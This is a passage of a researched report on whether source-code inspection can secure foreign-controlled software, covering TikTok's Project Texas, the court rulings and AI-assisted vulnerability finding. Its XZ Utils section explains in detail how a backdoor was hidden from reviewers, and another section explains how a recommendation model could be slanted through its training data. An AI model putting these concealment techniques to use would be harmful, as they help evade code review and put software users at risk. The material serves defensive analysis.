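The rules were looser for TikTok's servers, which store the videos and select what each user sees. At its 2023 briefing, TikTok described a system in which no software could run until Oracle had inspected and digitally signed it. But under the draft in the U.S. Supreme Court appendix, Oracle could inspect changes to the server software up to 30 days after they went live. Oracle still had to sign the list of components beforehand, but it could do so without finishing its inspection. The delay would have let TikTok repair its servers quickly, but a malicious change could also have run for up to a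 month before Oracle inspected it.

### The power to switch TikTok off

Only ByteDance could alter its source code. If Oracle found a flaw, it could ask for a repair but could not make one itself.

ByteDance had three days to respond to such a request with a plan. If it refused or failed to act, Oracle had to look for another way to keep TikTok within the agreement. If there was none, Oracle would announce that it would suspend all or part of the American service in two to four days. ByteDance could prevent this by fixing the problem to Oracle's satisfaction or getting a waiver from the government. Two of the three USDS directors could also stop the suspension by certifying, with detailed reasons, that it was unnecessary.

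If the directors and Oracle disagreed over whether the code was secure, the directors' view prevailed, but Oracle could appeal to the government, whose decision was final. TikTok also told the court that it had agreed to a "shut-down option" under which the government could suspend the app for certain violations.

It is hard to know how often anyone would have used these powers. Shutting down such a popular app over one unrepaired flaw would have been drastic, and ByteDance might have counted on nobody doing it. The option of suspending only part of the service made the threat more believable.

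Some people thought the draft agreement would give the government too much power. According to ETCentric's *Plans for TikTok Containment Would Give Feds Broad Power*, which summarised a Forbes report on the draft, the Justice and Defense Departments could have inspected TikTok's American offices and servers with little or no notice. They could also have blocked changes to its moderation policies. *U.S. Emulates Communist China in New TikTok Draft Agreement*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, compared the terms to Chinese government practice. The concern has some force, because powers that would have protected Americans from Chinese manipulation could also have let their own government influence what people said on TikTok.

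### Checking the recommendation system

TikTok's recommendation system picks a pool of videos that a user might like, then uses machine-learning models to score and rank them. Its behaviour depends on numbers that the models learn from data, so reading the source code is not enough to predict what people will see. Here is a much simplified version:

`score = a * chance_of_finishing + b * chance_of_sharing`

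Suppose the system is choosing between two videos for one user. It estimates a 60% chance that she will finish a football video and a 10% chance that she will share it. For a video of a protest, the estimates are 50% and 40%. The results depend on the values of `a` and `b`:

| Values | Football video | Protest video | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | Football |
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Protest |

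The line of code is the same in both cases. An inspector could easily check two numbers, but a real model has far too many to check one by one. Someone who wanted to hide protest videos could also leave the formula unchanged and train the model on misleading data, so that it underestimated how many people would watch them.

The draft accounted for this by defining the recommendation system to include its "statistical weights and parameters" as well as its code, and by requiring USDS to train the American version entirely inside Oracle's cloud. Oracle would regularly test the software and its data to see whether the system worked as documented. It would run similar checks on TikTok's moderation and on the rules for manually promoting or hiding particular videos. A council of at least three outside experts would advise USDS on these policies.

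The Security Committee and the outside monitor could not formally find a fault "based solely on outcome-based evidence". If Oracle had noticed that videos about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests had almost disappeared from American feeds, it would still have needed other evidence, such as a rule in the software that did not match the documentation.

TikTok had a reasonable argument for this limit. Models trained on users' behaviour can produce lopsided results without anyone intending them, and a company should not have to answer for every odd pattern. But one of the government's main worries was that somebody would deliberately slant a model through its training data. The limit would have made that especially hard to prove, because the model's results may be the clearest evidence of it.

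If the committee and the monitor found a fault, ByteDance had to correct it. If it would not or could not, the government could publish the finding after giving ByteDance two days to comment. Oracle could presumably also have demanded a change to the code and threatened suspension.

### How the plan compared with the Huawei centre

| | Huawei centre | TikTok draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | About 40 vetted Huawei employees, under the NCSC's direction | Oracle and a separate inspector, both subject to government approval |
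| Who pays | Huawei | TikTok and ByteDance |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody at the centre, since phone companies decide what to install | Oracle, for app updates, with an appeal to the government in disputes |
| Who publishes findings | The Oversight Board, in public annual reports until 2021 | Nobody regularly, though USDS, Oracle or the government could publish some findings |

On paper, the American inspectors had two powers that the Huawei centre lacked. They could hold back an app update, and they controlled the build.

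The inspected company paid the inspectors under both arrangements. Oracle was not part of TikTok, and the draft barred it from acquiring a stake, but it had a reason not to be too difficult if it wanted to keep TikTok's valuable contract. To reduce this pressure, the draft prevented TikTok from dismissing Oracle without the government's consent and let Oracle complain to the government if TikTok did not pay enough for a proper inspection.

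The public would have learned much less from the American plan than from the British one. Oracle and the source-code inspector would have sent their regular reports to the government and the companies. USDS or Oracle could have disclosed a flaw under certain conditions, normally after ByteDance had repaired it. The draft's rules on code inspection did not require an annual public report like the ones that revealed Huawei's poor engineering, so outsiders would have had little way to tell whether TikTok's code was improving.

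### What was actually running

Oracle started work before the draft was finished. It was storing all new American user data by the summer of 2022, and TikTok says Oracle began reviewing the app's source code in August 2022. The first Dedicated Transparency Center opened in Maryland in January 2023.

According to a later TikTok timeline, Oracle began reviewing the app's "entire" source code in July 2023. That was about eleven months after Oracle first looked at the code, and TikTok's timelines do not explain the delay. The draft agreement would have given Oracle 180 days to finish its first full inspection once USDS was operating, but the deadline was not binding because nobody had signed the agreement.

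The timelines also differ on when TikTok limited access to its Oracle cloud to USDS staff, with October 2022 in the earlier one and January 2023 in the later one. TikTok may have made the change in stages, but the discrepancy leaves some doubt about when the separation took effect.

In May 2024, TikTok briefed Matt Perault again. His article, Perault (2024), *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?*, relies entirely on the company's account.

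| Part of the plan | Position in May 2024, according to TikTok |
|---|---|
| USDS | Running, with over 2,000 staff, up from about 700 in January 2023 |
| Independent board | Not in place, as the government had not approved TikTok's nominees |
| Oracle's cloud | Serving every American user |
| Oracle's code review | Under way in Maryland, Colorado, Britain and Australia |
| Separate source-code inspection | Planned, with three firms that TikTok had not named publicly |
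| Protective software on phones | Unfinished |
| Deletion of old American data held abroad | Unfinished, and the audit was incomplete |
| Compliance monitor and yearly auditor | Not in place |
| Government review of risks that Oracle found | Not in place |
| Switching off the app | Oracle was able to do it |

Most of the parts that worked were ones TikTok and Oracle could run by themselves, and most of the independent supervision was missing. TikTok could fairly blame some of this on the government, which would not approve directors or receive Oracle's warnings under an agreement it had not accepted. But USDS still answered to managers inside TikTok, and the public had to rely on the company's own account of most of what had been achieved.

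TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on Project Texas by May 2024. It had earlier estimated that the setup alone would cost $1.5 billion. The company also admitted to Perault that the complicated storage arrangements probably made the app work less well.

### Reports of gaps

While TikTok was building these defences, journalists and a former employee described cases in which ByteDance or the Chinese authorities had gained access to sensitive information. A House of Representatives committee collected many of these cases in a 2024 report, which is also in the U.S. Supreme Court appendix.

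In December 2022, Forbes reported that ByteDance employees had used TikTok data, including internet addresses, to track the locations of Forbes journalists. The committee's summary does not date the tracking, so we cannot tell from it whether this happened before or after TikTok restricted access to the Oracle cloud. Either way, the case showed that the government's fear of ByteDance misusing location data was realistic.

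Forbes reported in May 2023 that TikTok had stored American creators' tax details and Social Security numbers on servers in China, where ByteDance employees could access them. That November, it reported that Chinese cyber security officials had inspected, in person, an internal platform holding some of TikTok's most sensitive information. A former ByteDance employee alleged in a court filing that the Chinese Communist Party had used a backdoor in 2018 to spy on protesters in Hong Kong. This allegation is weak evidence about whether the new controls worked, because it concerns events before Project Texas and outside the United States.

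The report about creators' tax details is more directly relevant. Under the draft, ByteDance could receive data that creators had chosen to share to advance their commercial position on TikTok. Depending on how the government interpreted that exception, some of the financial records might have fallen outside the protected category, in which case even the strictest gateway would not have stopped them.

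Code inspection would also have done little to stop an employee with access to the data from sending it to a colleague in Beijing. The draft allowed USDS staff to communicate with ByteDance as long as the companies kept a log of electronic messages. An auditor could have used the log to discover a leak, but only after ByteDance had the data.

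## Why did the United States reject TikTok's plan, and what replaced it?

American officials told TikTok on 6 March 2023 that its draft agreement would not protect national security. After six months of study, they saw only one solution, which was for ByteDance to sell the American business to a buyer they trusted and for development of TikTok's source code and algorithm to move out of China. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance sold it, and the company challenged the law in court.

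Both sides had to set out their arguments in court. The U.S. government (2024) relied heavily on a sworn declaration by David Newman, the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, who had taken part in the negotiations. Christopher Simkins replied for TikTok. He had once represented the Justice Department on CFIUS and later co-founded a cyber security company. He saw only the public version of Newman's declaration, in which the government had blacked out whole paragraphs.

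### Two billion lines of code

Newman argued that TikTok's source code was too big for anyone to inspect completely. ByteDance had told the government in 2022 that it contained 2 billion lines. Newman compared that with 10 million for Zoom and about 50 million for Microsoft Windows. Oracle had estimated that it would need three years to review the code even if ByteDance stopped changing it, and ByteDance changed it regularly.

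The figure of 2 billion lines is fairly reliable, because it came from ByteDance and Simkins did not dispute it. TikTok's court petition mentioned only "millions of lines", according to CBS News, but the company was describing how hard the platform would be to rebuild, not giving a count. The three-year estimate is harder to judge, because Newman did not explain what kind of review Oracle had in mind.

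Three years contain about 750 working days, so Oracle would have had to review about 2.7 million lines a day. The draft agreement allowed only 180 days for the first inspection, or about 129 working days. The last column of this table is based on one person carefully reading 2,000 lines a day, a generous rate.

| Task | Lines of code | Working days | Lines a day | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
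| Whole platform, Oracle's estimate | 2 billion | 750 | 2.7 million | About 1,300 |
| Whole platform, draft's deadline | 2 billion | 129 | 15.5 million | About 7,750 |
| iPhone app only, draft's deadline | 18.6 million | 129 | 144,000 | 72 |

Oracle was not going to hire thousands of people to read code, so software tools would have had to do most of the review, which Simkins considered normal. The tools scan the code for known kinds of flaw and compare any open-source software in it with the published originals. Specialists then read selected parts. After the first review, they need to examine only what has changed. Simkins said he had organised reviews of systems at least as large as TikTok, and that the structure of the code mattered more than its length.

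He also thought Newman's comparisons were misleading. Zoom and Windows are programs that run on a customer's device, while the 2 billion lines included the software on TikTok's servers. A fairer comparison might be Google, which reportedly had 2 billion lines in 2015. TikTok's iPhone app had 18.6 million lines, less than 1% of the total.

Based on the arithmetic, Oracle could not have read every line by hand, but a targeted review might still have worked. Reviewers could have concentrated on the riskiest code, such as the code that reads a phone's contact list or sends data out of Oracle's cloud. The 72 readers in the last row are nearly twice the staff of the Huawei centre, but a company of Oracle's size could have found them. But a targeted review gives much less assurance about the code nobody chose to read, and ByteDance's engineers knew the code better than the people choosing what to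 review. Oracle had been reviewing TikTok's code since 2022, and a record of what it had found and missed would have been better evidence than either man's opinion.

### What would still have reached ByteDance

Newman's most basic objection was that the draft kept ByteDance involved in the American service. ByteDance's engineers in China would have kept writing the code. Its negotiators expected staff at USDS, the American subsidiary, to meet often with the rest of TikTok and to continue using Lark, ByteDance's office messaging system.

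People who knew how TikTok worked had told investigators that employees used Lark to send one another significant amounts of restricted American data, which ended up on servers in China. According to Newman's summary of these interviews, one search tool let staff in the United States and China collect user information in bulk based on what people posted about subjects such as gun control, abortion and religion. This is serious evidence of, at the very least, careless handling. But Newman did not name the witnesses, and at least some of the practices dated from 2022, when Project Texas was far from complete.

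Simkins replied that the draft's restrictions on data would have covered Lark too, and that an auditor who thought Lark unsafe could have demanded a change. He found nothing in the record showing that the government had ever asked TikTok to ban such tools. He also said that contact with a foreign parent was normal. The government had approved similar independent boards in hundreds of agreements, and they were meant to control such contact, not end it.

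The Justice Department (2024) found a tension between TikTok's claim that the draft would insulate its American business from Chinese influence and its claim that the business was too closely integrated with ByteDance to sell. TikTok could answer that it had never promised to stop using ByteDance's code, only to let Americans decide whether to release it. Even so, a company that cannot function without its parent's engineers is in a weak position to refuse the code they send.

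The two sides also disagreed about how much data the draft would let ByteDance receive. It protected most personal information but exempted a category called "Excepted Data". Newman said this category included data from creators, engineering data and online shopping records, and he called it "a large loophole" because users could agree to share more. ByteDance could also have obtained protected data for certain purposes, including lawsuits, fraud investigations and emergencies such as a user's suicide attempt.

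Simkins described much narrower exceptions. The government would have had to approve the written rules for releasing protected data, and USDS would have handed over specific records instead of letting ByteDance search for them. When TikTok needed a username or phone number to direct a user's traffic to the American service, it would have sent only a hash, a code computed from the original.

Simkins's claim that the hashes would be exceptionally hard to reverse depends on ByteDance not getting the secret key used to make them. With the key, ByteDance could use a computer to hash all 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers and look for a match.

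Simkins had a stronger argument about anonymous data. Newman cited a study in which researchers concluded that 15 demographic details were enough to identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. That is a good reason to distrust a company that promises to remove people's names before sharing their records, but under the draft, protected data would have stayed protected even with the names removed.

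### Could anyone have caught a breach?

Newman compared TikTok with an easier case, in which a Chinese company invests in an American business near a military base. The government can require a fence, a guard who checks identity documents, and a rule that no Chinese citizen may enter. Anyone who watches the camera footage can see whether the business is complying.

TikTok's staff could have broken the agreement while appearing to do ordinary work. They can "heat" a video, which means manually showing it to more people. An employee might heat a video attacking America's support for an ally because it was already popular, because it was newsworthy, or because somebody in Beijing had asked for it. The source code would be identical in all three cases. Newman therefore argued that China could misuse TikTok even if Oracle had verified every line of code.

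Simkins pointed out that heating leaves records. TikTok gave each promotional campaign an identification number, and under the draft USDS would have had to approve the campaign before Americans saw the videos. Oracle and an outside monitor would then have compared the records with TikTok's written policies. These checks would have made it hard for ByteDance to promote videos without the Americans knowing. They would have been less useful if someone at USDS had approved a campaign under pressure and given an ordinary commercial reason.

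Outsiders had tried to detect manipulation by counting videos. In 2023 the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American research group, found that hashtags about the Uyghurs appeared about 11 times as often on Instagram as on TikTok, and hashtags about Tibet about 37 times as often. Based on the number of people on each platform, the group expected them to appear between 1.5 and 2 times as often on Instagram. The government cited the study in court.

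Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley who gave evidence for TikTok, criticised the study for counting every post since each platform began. Instagram opened in 2010 and TikTok in 2017, so Instagram had years of posts about Tibet from before TikTok existed. TikTok's users were also younger, and the study counted posts instead of views. Because of these problems, the study cannot settle whether TikTok was hiding videos.

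The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. It did say that ByteDance and TikTok had censored material outside China in response to Chinese demands, but blacked out the details, so the public cannot assess how similar those cases were.

Officials doubted that they could detect a breach, so they would have had to trust ByteDance not to commit one. Newman gave several reasons for refusing, including that Chinese law could forbid ByteDance to reveal any help it gave the state. Another official added in a declaration that the company had an internal Communist Party committee with at least 138 members at its Beijing office. Defence contractors usually obey such agreements to keep profitable government work, but Newman thought a company under a hostile state's control might put that state's aims first.

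One of his examples is weak because it came 15 months after officials had rejected the draft. In June 2024 the Federal Trade Commission referred a complaint against TikTok to the Justice Department, alleging that the company had broken children's privacy law despite a 2019 settlement. The referral cannot have influenced the officials' decision, although the conduct it concerned may have come before it.

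Simkins assumed that the threat from China was high and did not ask the government to trust ByteDance. He argued that Oracle, USDS and several outside auditors would do the most important work. TikTok would pay for them, so he did not consider the government's shortage of staff a good objection. He concluded that the draft would control the risk "if implemented as written".

The two men differed mainly on that condition. Newman doubted that anyone could tell whether ByteDance was implementing the draft as written. Oracle might see a file being sent to Beijing, but it could not see what ByteDance did with the file or know what Chinese officials had asked for. Simkins's answer is persuasive for breaches that leave a trace in Oracle's systems, such as an unreviewed update or an unexpected transfer. It is less persuasive for permitted transfers that ByteDance later misused in China.

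The same problem limited the government's power to suspend the app. That power was a strong threat only if somebody noticed a breach. Newman complained that officials could use it only for listed violations, such as releasing unreviewed code or failing to pay Oracle, and not simply because intelligence agencies had become worried. Simkins replied that the government alone would decide whether a violation had occurred, and that a suspension had to take effect within three days. He knew of no other CFIUS agreement with such a strong remedy.

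### Did the government walk away?

TikTok said the government had essentially abandoned the talks after receiving the draft, according to the Star Tribune's *TikTok compares itself to foreign-owned American news outlets*. Until then both sides had taken the negotiations seriously. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls and nine written presentations.

Newman listed further contacts after August 2022. Officials met ByteDance or its advisers twice in September to discuss source code. In October they asked for annexes the company had not supplied, and in January 2023 they sent questions about recent news reports. In September 2023 they were still discussing how to separate the source code from ByteDance, though by then they would accept only a sale.

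The government did not break off contact, but TikTok had some reason to feel shut out. When ByteDance asked for a meeting in November 2022, Treasury officials replied that the draft was still under review. According to Newman, officials rejected the draft at a meeting the following March and demanded a sale. Newman does not mention them telling TikTok which terms it could have changed. They may have thought this pointless, because no new wording would have removed ByteDance's ties to China. But some of Newman's complaints were easier to fix. TikTok might have agreed to give up Lark, for example, if officials had asked.

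### What the courts decided

The 2024 law made it illegal to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold the American business. The President had to determine that a sale would end Chinese control. The sale also had to rule out any continuing "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm.

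TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and that the draft agreement would have dealt with the danger while restricting speech less. Congress had sent such cases directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, so there was no trial, and the judges relied on written evidence and legal argument.

The judges upheld the law on 6 December 2024. They assumed that the strictest constitutional test applied, and so asked whether TikTok's draft plan would have achieved the government's goals "equally or almost equally effectively". TikTok said the court needed further proceedings to establish the facts about Oracle's review. The judges disagreed. The government accepted that Oracle could speed up the work with standard methods and that the draft set a deadline of 180 days, and doubted only that the result would be good enough.

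The D.C. Circuit called this a dispute about judgement, not fact, and held that courts should not substitute their own judgement on national security for the government's. It wrote that the result would have been the same even if TikTok had been right about every disputed fact. The judges also saw a constitutional problem in the draft, because the power to suspend TikTok would have closely involved the American government in running a platform for speech. A sale would avoid this.

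The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, 30 days after agreeing to hear the case. It applied a less demanding test, under which Congress did not have to choose the option that restricted speech least. The court dismissed the draft agreement and several other alternatives together in two paragraphs. It upheld the law because of the danger to Americans' data, and did not decide whether the fear of covert manipulation would have justified it.

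A trial might have helped resolve at least one disagreement. Newman said ByteDance would never agree to stop sending American data to Beijing to train the algorithm, and the Supreme Court repeated this as the government's account. Simkins said USDS would train the American system in Oracle's cloud, as the draft required. Both could be partly right if ByteDance planned to use some of the permitted data for its own development work, but neither court determined what data would have gone to China.

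The courts ruled that the government was entitled to reject Oracle's review, but they did not decide whether the review would have failed. No judge compared Oracle's methods with those of other inspectors or asked how often its engineers could find malicious code in a test.

### The joint venture of January 2026

TikTok briefly went offline in the United States after the ruling (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025). The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement, and the parties did not complete a deal until late January 2026.

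According to a May summary from Senator Edward Markey's office (2026), ByteDance sold TikTok's American operations to a joint venture called TikTok USDS, which has the same initials as the old subsidiary. ByteDance kept the recommendation algorithm and licensed it to the new company. Oracle became the "Trusted Security Partner".

Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had opposed the 2024 law because he thought it would force TikTok to shut down. He now argued that the deal violated the spirit of that law, and possibly the letter, because the licence left ByteDance and the joint venture with an operational relationship. How close that relationship is depends on the licence's terms, which he asked the joint venture to disclose. The connection may be slight if ByteDance handed over one copy of the algorithm and the joint venture now develops it alone, but if ByteDance keeps supplying new versions,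 the joint venture depends on it in much the way that worried Newman.

Perault had expected a buyer to abandon Project Texas to save money and improve the app, and to rely on being American to reassure the government. Instead, the joint venture kept two of the plan's main features, Oracle's storage of American users' data and the requirement for source code review.

The draft put Oracle in charge of inspecting the code, but it is less clear who reviews it now. In a letter to Oracle's two chief executives, Markey (2026) wrote that the joint venture's own employees would review the code and that Oracle would "assist". He asked whether Oracle's staff would read any code or only check that the joint venture had done so. This matters because a company that wants to release an update has a reason to approve it quickly. The new arrangement does address one of the government's main complaints about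 the draft, since the reviewers no longer work for a ByteDance subsidiary.

Markey also asked whether anyone had finished reviewing the code that ByteDance originally licensed. He told the joint venture that TikTok's "various algorithms" contained an estimated 2 billion lines. That is probably too high for the algorithms alone, since ByteDance gave the figure for the entire platform. But reviewers still have difficulty telling a commercial feature from a political one by reading the code, as Newman described in court. The government had argued that code review could not solve this problem while ByteDance owned TikTok. It now relies on code review, together with new owners, to control the risk from an algorithm that ByteDance still owns.

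### Retraining and urgent repairs

The joint venture's other main safeguard is to retrain the recommendation system on American users' data. If ByteDance had trained the system to underestimate interest in protest videos, retraining it on what Americans actually watch could correct the estimates.

If the engineers only adjust ByteDance's existing model, some of the old bias could survive the retraining. Retraining also would not remove a separate rule that hid protest videos after the model had ranked them. Markey asked whether the company would retrain the whole system or only parts of it, which data it would use, and when it would finish.

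It is also unclear how much of this is new. TikTok told Perault in May 2024 that American staff were already doing all training on protected American data inside Oracle's cloud. The joint venture may be rebuilding models that were previously trained on other data, which would add a real safeguard, but it may only be continuing the earlier practice under new ownership.

Markey's hardest question was about urgent repairs. For example, criminals might discover a way to take over TikTok accounts, and ByteDance might supply a repair containing 5,000 changed lines, of which perhaps 50 fix the flaw. If the reviewers spent a week reading the rest, the criminals would have another week to steal accounts, but approving everything the same afternoon could let in malicious code that ByteDance had hidden among the other 4,950 lines.

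The draft agreement had favoured speed by letting Oracle inspect some changes to TikTok's server code after they went live. The joint venture could reduce the risk by accepting only the lines needed for a repair, or by having its own engineers write it. Both methods require American staff who understand the code well enough to work without ByteDance's help.

Senator Edward Markey's office said he had asked the joint venture how it would balance careful review against urgent repairs, and whether any data about users or models could flow back to ByteDance. Markey said Oracle had already refused his staff's repeated requests for a briefing. He asked it to answer in writing by 18 June 2026 and to supply the contract that sets out its duties.

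## Can code inspection find deliberate sabotage?

American officials doubted that anyone could tell a politically motivated change to TikTok from an ordinary commercial one. The inspectors in Banbury had a similar problem telling sabotage from mistakes. They found hundreds of flaws in Huawei's products, which the NCSC blamed on poor engineering and not Chinese state interference, but a skilled saboteur would have tried to make deliberate flaws look like mistakes.

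Inspectors can find a planted flaw the same way they find any other. Proving that somebody planted it usually takes more evidence, such as signs of concealment or a record of who changed the code and when.

### How careless engineering protects a saboteur

Suppose an inspector finds a missing length check in a base station's software. Engineers often forget such checks, but this one is missing from code that outsiders can reach, where a spy would want a flaw. The inspector guesses that a planted flaw is 20 times as likely as an accidental one to be in such a place.

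How suspicious the inspector should be depends on how many accidental flaws the product has. The table compares two imaginary products, each with one planted flaw.

| | Tidy product | Untidy product |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental flaws | 9 | 999 |
| Odds that a given flaw is the planted one | 1 to 9 | 1 to 999 |
| Odds after allowing for its location | 20 to 9 | 20 to 999 |
| Probability that somebody planted it | 69% | 2% |

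A flaw that is probably sabotage in a tidy product is almost certainly a mistake in an untidy one. The code in Huawei's 4G base station was untidy, with roughly 1,200 unsafe function calls, and a saboteur who left out a length check at one of them would have looked like a careless engineer.

The inspector would report the flaw whether it was deliberate or accidental, and the company would repair it. A saboteur would lose that flaw without facing an accusation, and might have planted others, only one of which needs to survive. If inspectors catch 80% of flaws, the chance that they catch all of five planted ones is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

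Concealment is better evidence of intent, because people don't usually hide things by accident, but it may not reveal what they intended. Huawei's engineers probably labelled an unsafe function "safe" to get around a coding rule, not to help a spy. Even a secret password can have an ordinary purpose. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) reports that network router makers often build one in so their staff can fix problems remotely. An attacker who learns the password gets the same access.

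### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-known recent case of sabotage in source code involved free software that anyone could inspect. XZ Utils is a set of data-compression tools included in many versions of Linux. In February and March 2024, somebody released two versions of it containing a backdoor. The backdoor interfered with SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to computers remotely, and seemed likely to let an attacker in without a valid login.

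Volunteers reviewing XZ Utils would normally have looked at its public repository, where the project keeps its source code. Most of the malicious code was there, but it was scrambled inside two compressed files that looked like test data. Developers test compression programs on damaged files, so a reviewer would not have expected these to make sense. No test in the first malicious version used them.

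The saboteur had added the instruction that unpacked the hidden code only to the release packages, the bundles of source code that the makers of Linux systems download and build, and not to the repository. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explained that someone could look through the repository, notice nothing wrong, and then download a package containing the backdoor.

The hidden code added the backdoor only during certain builds for common Linux systems, and it stayed inactive when it detected some of the tools programmers use to examine running software.

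Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered the backdoor by running the program. On a test version of the Debian Linux system, SSH logins were using too much processing power, and failed logins took 0.8 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. A tool that checks for memory errors was also reporting problems. Freund traced the delay to XZ Utils and warned other developers on 29 March 2024 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). Most Linux systems that had adopted the malicious versions were still at the testing stage.

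In the same message, Freund explained why this was probably not an honest mistake or a break-in. The person who added the files had spent weeks discussing "fixes" for the errors that the backdoor caused, and had released the second version partly to hide those errors. An inspector who receives only a finished copy of the code would not have this kind of evidence, because it comes from a project's history and correspondence.

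The contributor, who used the name Jia Tan, had earned the right to publish releases. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Jia Tan spent two years building trust through a large volume of legitimate work. A background check on the code's origin would have shown a trusted contributor with a good record.

After the discovery, developers went back through that record. Velvindron (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that the same contributor had disabled a sandbox, a protection that limits what a program can do if an attacker takes it over. A stray full stop in a build file made a test for the sandbox fail every time. Anyone who had noticed it a month earlier would almost certainly have taken it for a typing error.

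The Huawei centre's methods could have caught the backdoor, depending on which source code the inspectors used. A program built from the public repository would have differed from the binary in use. But if the inspectors had used the release package and copied the official build process, the binaries could have matched perfectly, with the backdoor in both. The comparison works only if inspectors start from the code they have read and ask about every file in the package that is not in the repository.

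Nobody had hired a team to inspect XZ Utils, so it is not a fair test of what a professional centre could find. Full-time inspectors might have asked why no test used two of the test files. But XZ Utils also has far less code to inspect than a telecoms product, and its backdoor slowed down logins. A backdoor without that side effect could have lasted much longer, and nobody knows how many remain undiscovered.

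An inspector who approved the version released before February 2024 could not have found this backdoor, because it was added in the next one. An inspection covers only one version, so a government that relies on it has to check updates before they reach users, as Oracle would have done with TikTok's app.

### Microsoft, Kaspersky and ArcSight

Microsoft has let approved governments read the source code of Windows and other products since 2003, under its Government Security Program. Russia and China were among the first to join. Visitors examine the code under Microsoft's supervision, and the programme publishes nothing like the Oversight Board's annual reports, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the inspections are. If Windows has about 50 million lines, as the US government told the court in the TikTok case, visitors can read only a small part of it. That may still be enough to check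 a specific suspicion or better protect their own systems.

Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, opened a similar "transparency centre" in Zurich in 2018. It invited governments and business customers to read its code and compare a fresh build with the published product. In its *Final Determination* (2024), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security nevertheless barred Kaspersky from new American sales of its antivirus and cyber security software from 20 July 2024, and from updating existing copies from 29 September.

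The bureau worried that Russian law could oblige Kaspersky to help Russia's intelligence services. Antivirus software has full access to the device it protects, and the company can update its detection rules daily. Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia could not link data to particular people and that it had safeguards against malicious code. The bureau answered that managers could rewrite internal policies and that engineers could get around them by designing flaws into the source code.

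It also pointed out that Kaspersky could do harm without adding malicious code. The company could tell Russian hackers which American computers ran software with a known weakness. It could also delay an update to a chosen customer, so that the antivirus program failed to recognise a new virus. Reading the source code would not reveal either plan.

Kaspersky proposed technical safeguards and changes to its American staffing and operations. The bureau rejected them all, partly because none was "completely effective". No inspection could meet that standard, and the NCSC asked only for "sufficient" assurance about Huawei. The bureau's detailed reasoning is in a confidential appendix, so it is hard to know how strictly it applied the test. It still makes sense to treat the two products differently, because a phone company can isolate a base station from most of its network, but antivirus software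 cannot work without access to the files it scans.

The opposite worry arose over ArcSight, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise product that the Pentagon used to watch its computer networks for signs of attack. In October 2017, Reuters reported that the company had let Echelon, a Russian firm with military connections, examine ArcSight's source code on behalf of a Russian defence agency. Hewlett Packard Enterprise needed the agency's approval to sell ArcSight to Russia's public sector. The company said that the review took place under its supervision at a site outside Russia and found no backdoors.

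Russia had an understandable reason to look for American backdoors in a product that would guard its networks. But an inspector who finds an accidental flaw can pass it to an intelligence service instead of reporting it to the maker. Supervising visitors and keeping the code on site prevent copying, but a specialist can still remember a flaw. Reuters did not identify any attack that resulted from the review, so the danger remained theoretical.

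Other countries could have had the same worry about the Banbury centre. The NCSC is part of an intelligence agency, and it received reports of flaws in equipment that Huawei sold around the world, sometimes with details that Huawei only got later.

### Can AI find the flaws?

A shortage of skilled code reviewers limited the Huawei centre and cast doubt on Oracle's review of TikTok. AI models have removed much of that limit. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, models' scores rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

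Language models have helped find many more flaws in ordinary software. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October 2026 and credited language models with much of the discovery, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). It fixed another 1,093 in November, which brought the year's total to more than 5,100, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). A year earlier, it was fixing about 100 a month.

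*Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) describes a search of 25 projects. Some of the issues found were protections that had silently stopped working, similar to the XZ contributor's second trick, which relied on a misplaced full stop. An AI model can read code without tiring, so it is well suited to finding errors this small.

Repairs have not kept up. Since April 2026, Anthropic has run Project Glasswing, which uses its models to look for flaws in important software. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for open-source software as of 2 November:

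| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the outside check, so some may be false alarms. It says human review is the step that limits the process.

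Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 fixes because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, while Garrity counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed", according to *Glasswing* (2026) from the German site KIberblick. The share of reported flaws repaired is therefore about 12% on Anthropic's count and 4% on Garrity's.

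VulnCheck also stressed, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September. But the dashboard's total rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from the 421 recorded in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Repairs were continuing, though the models flagged nearly 12,000 more possible flaws in those two months.

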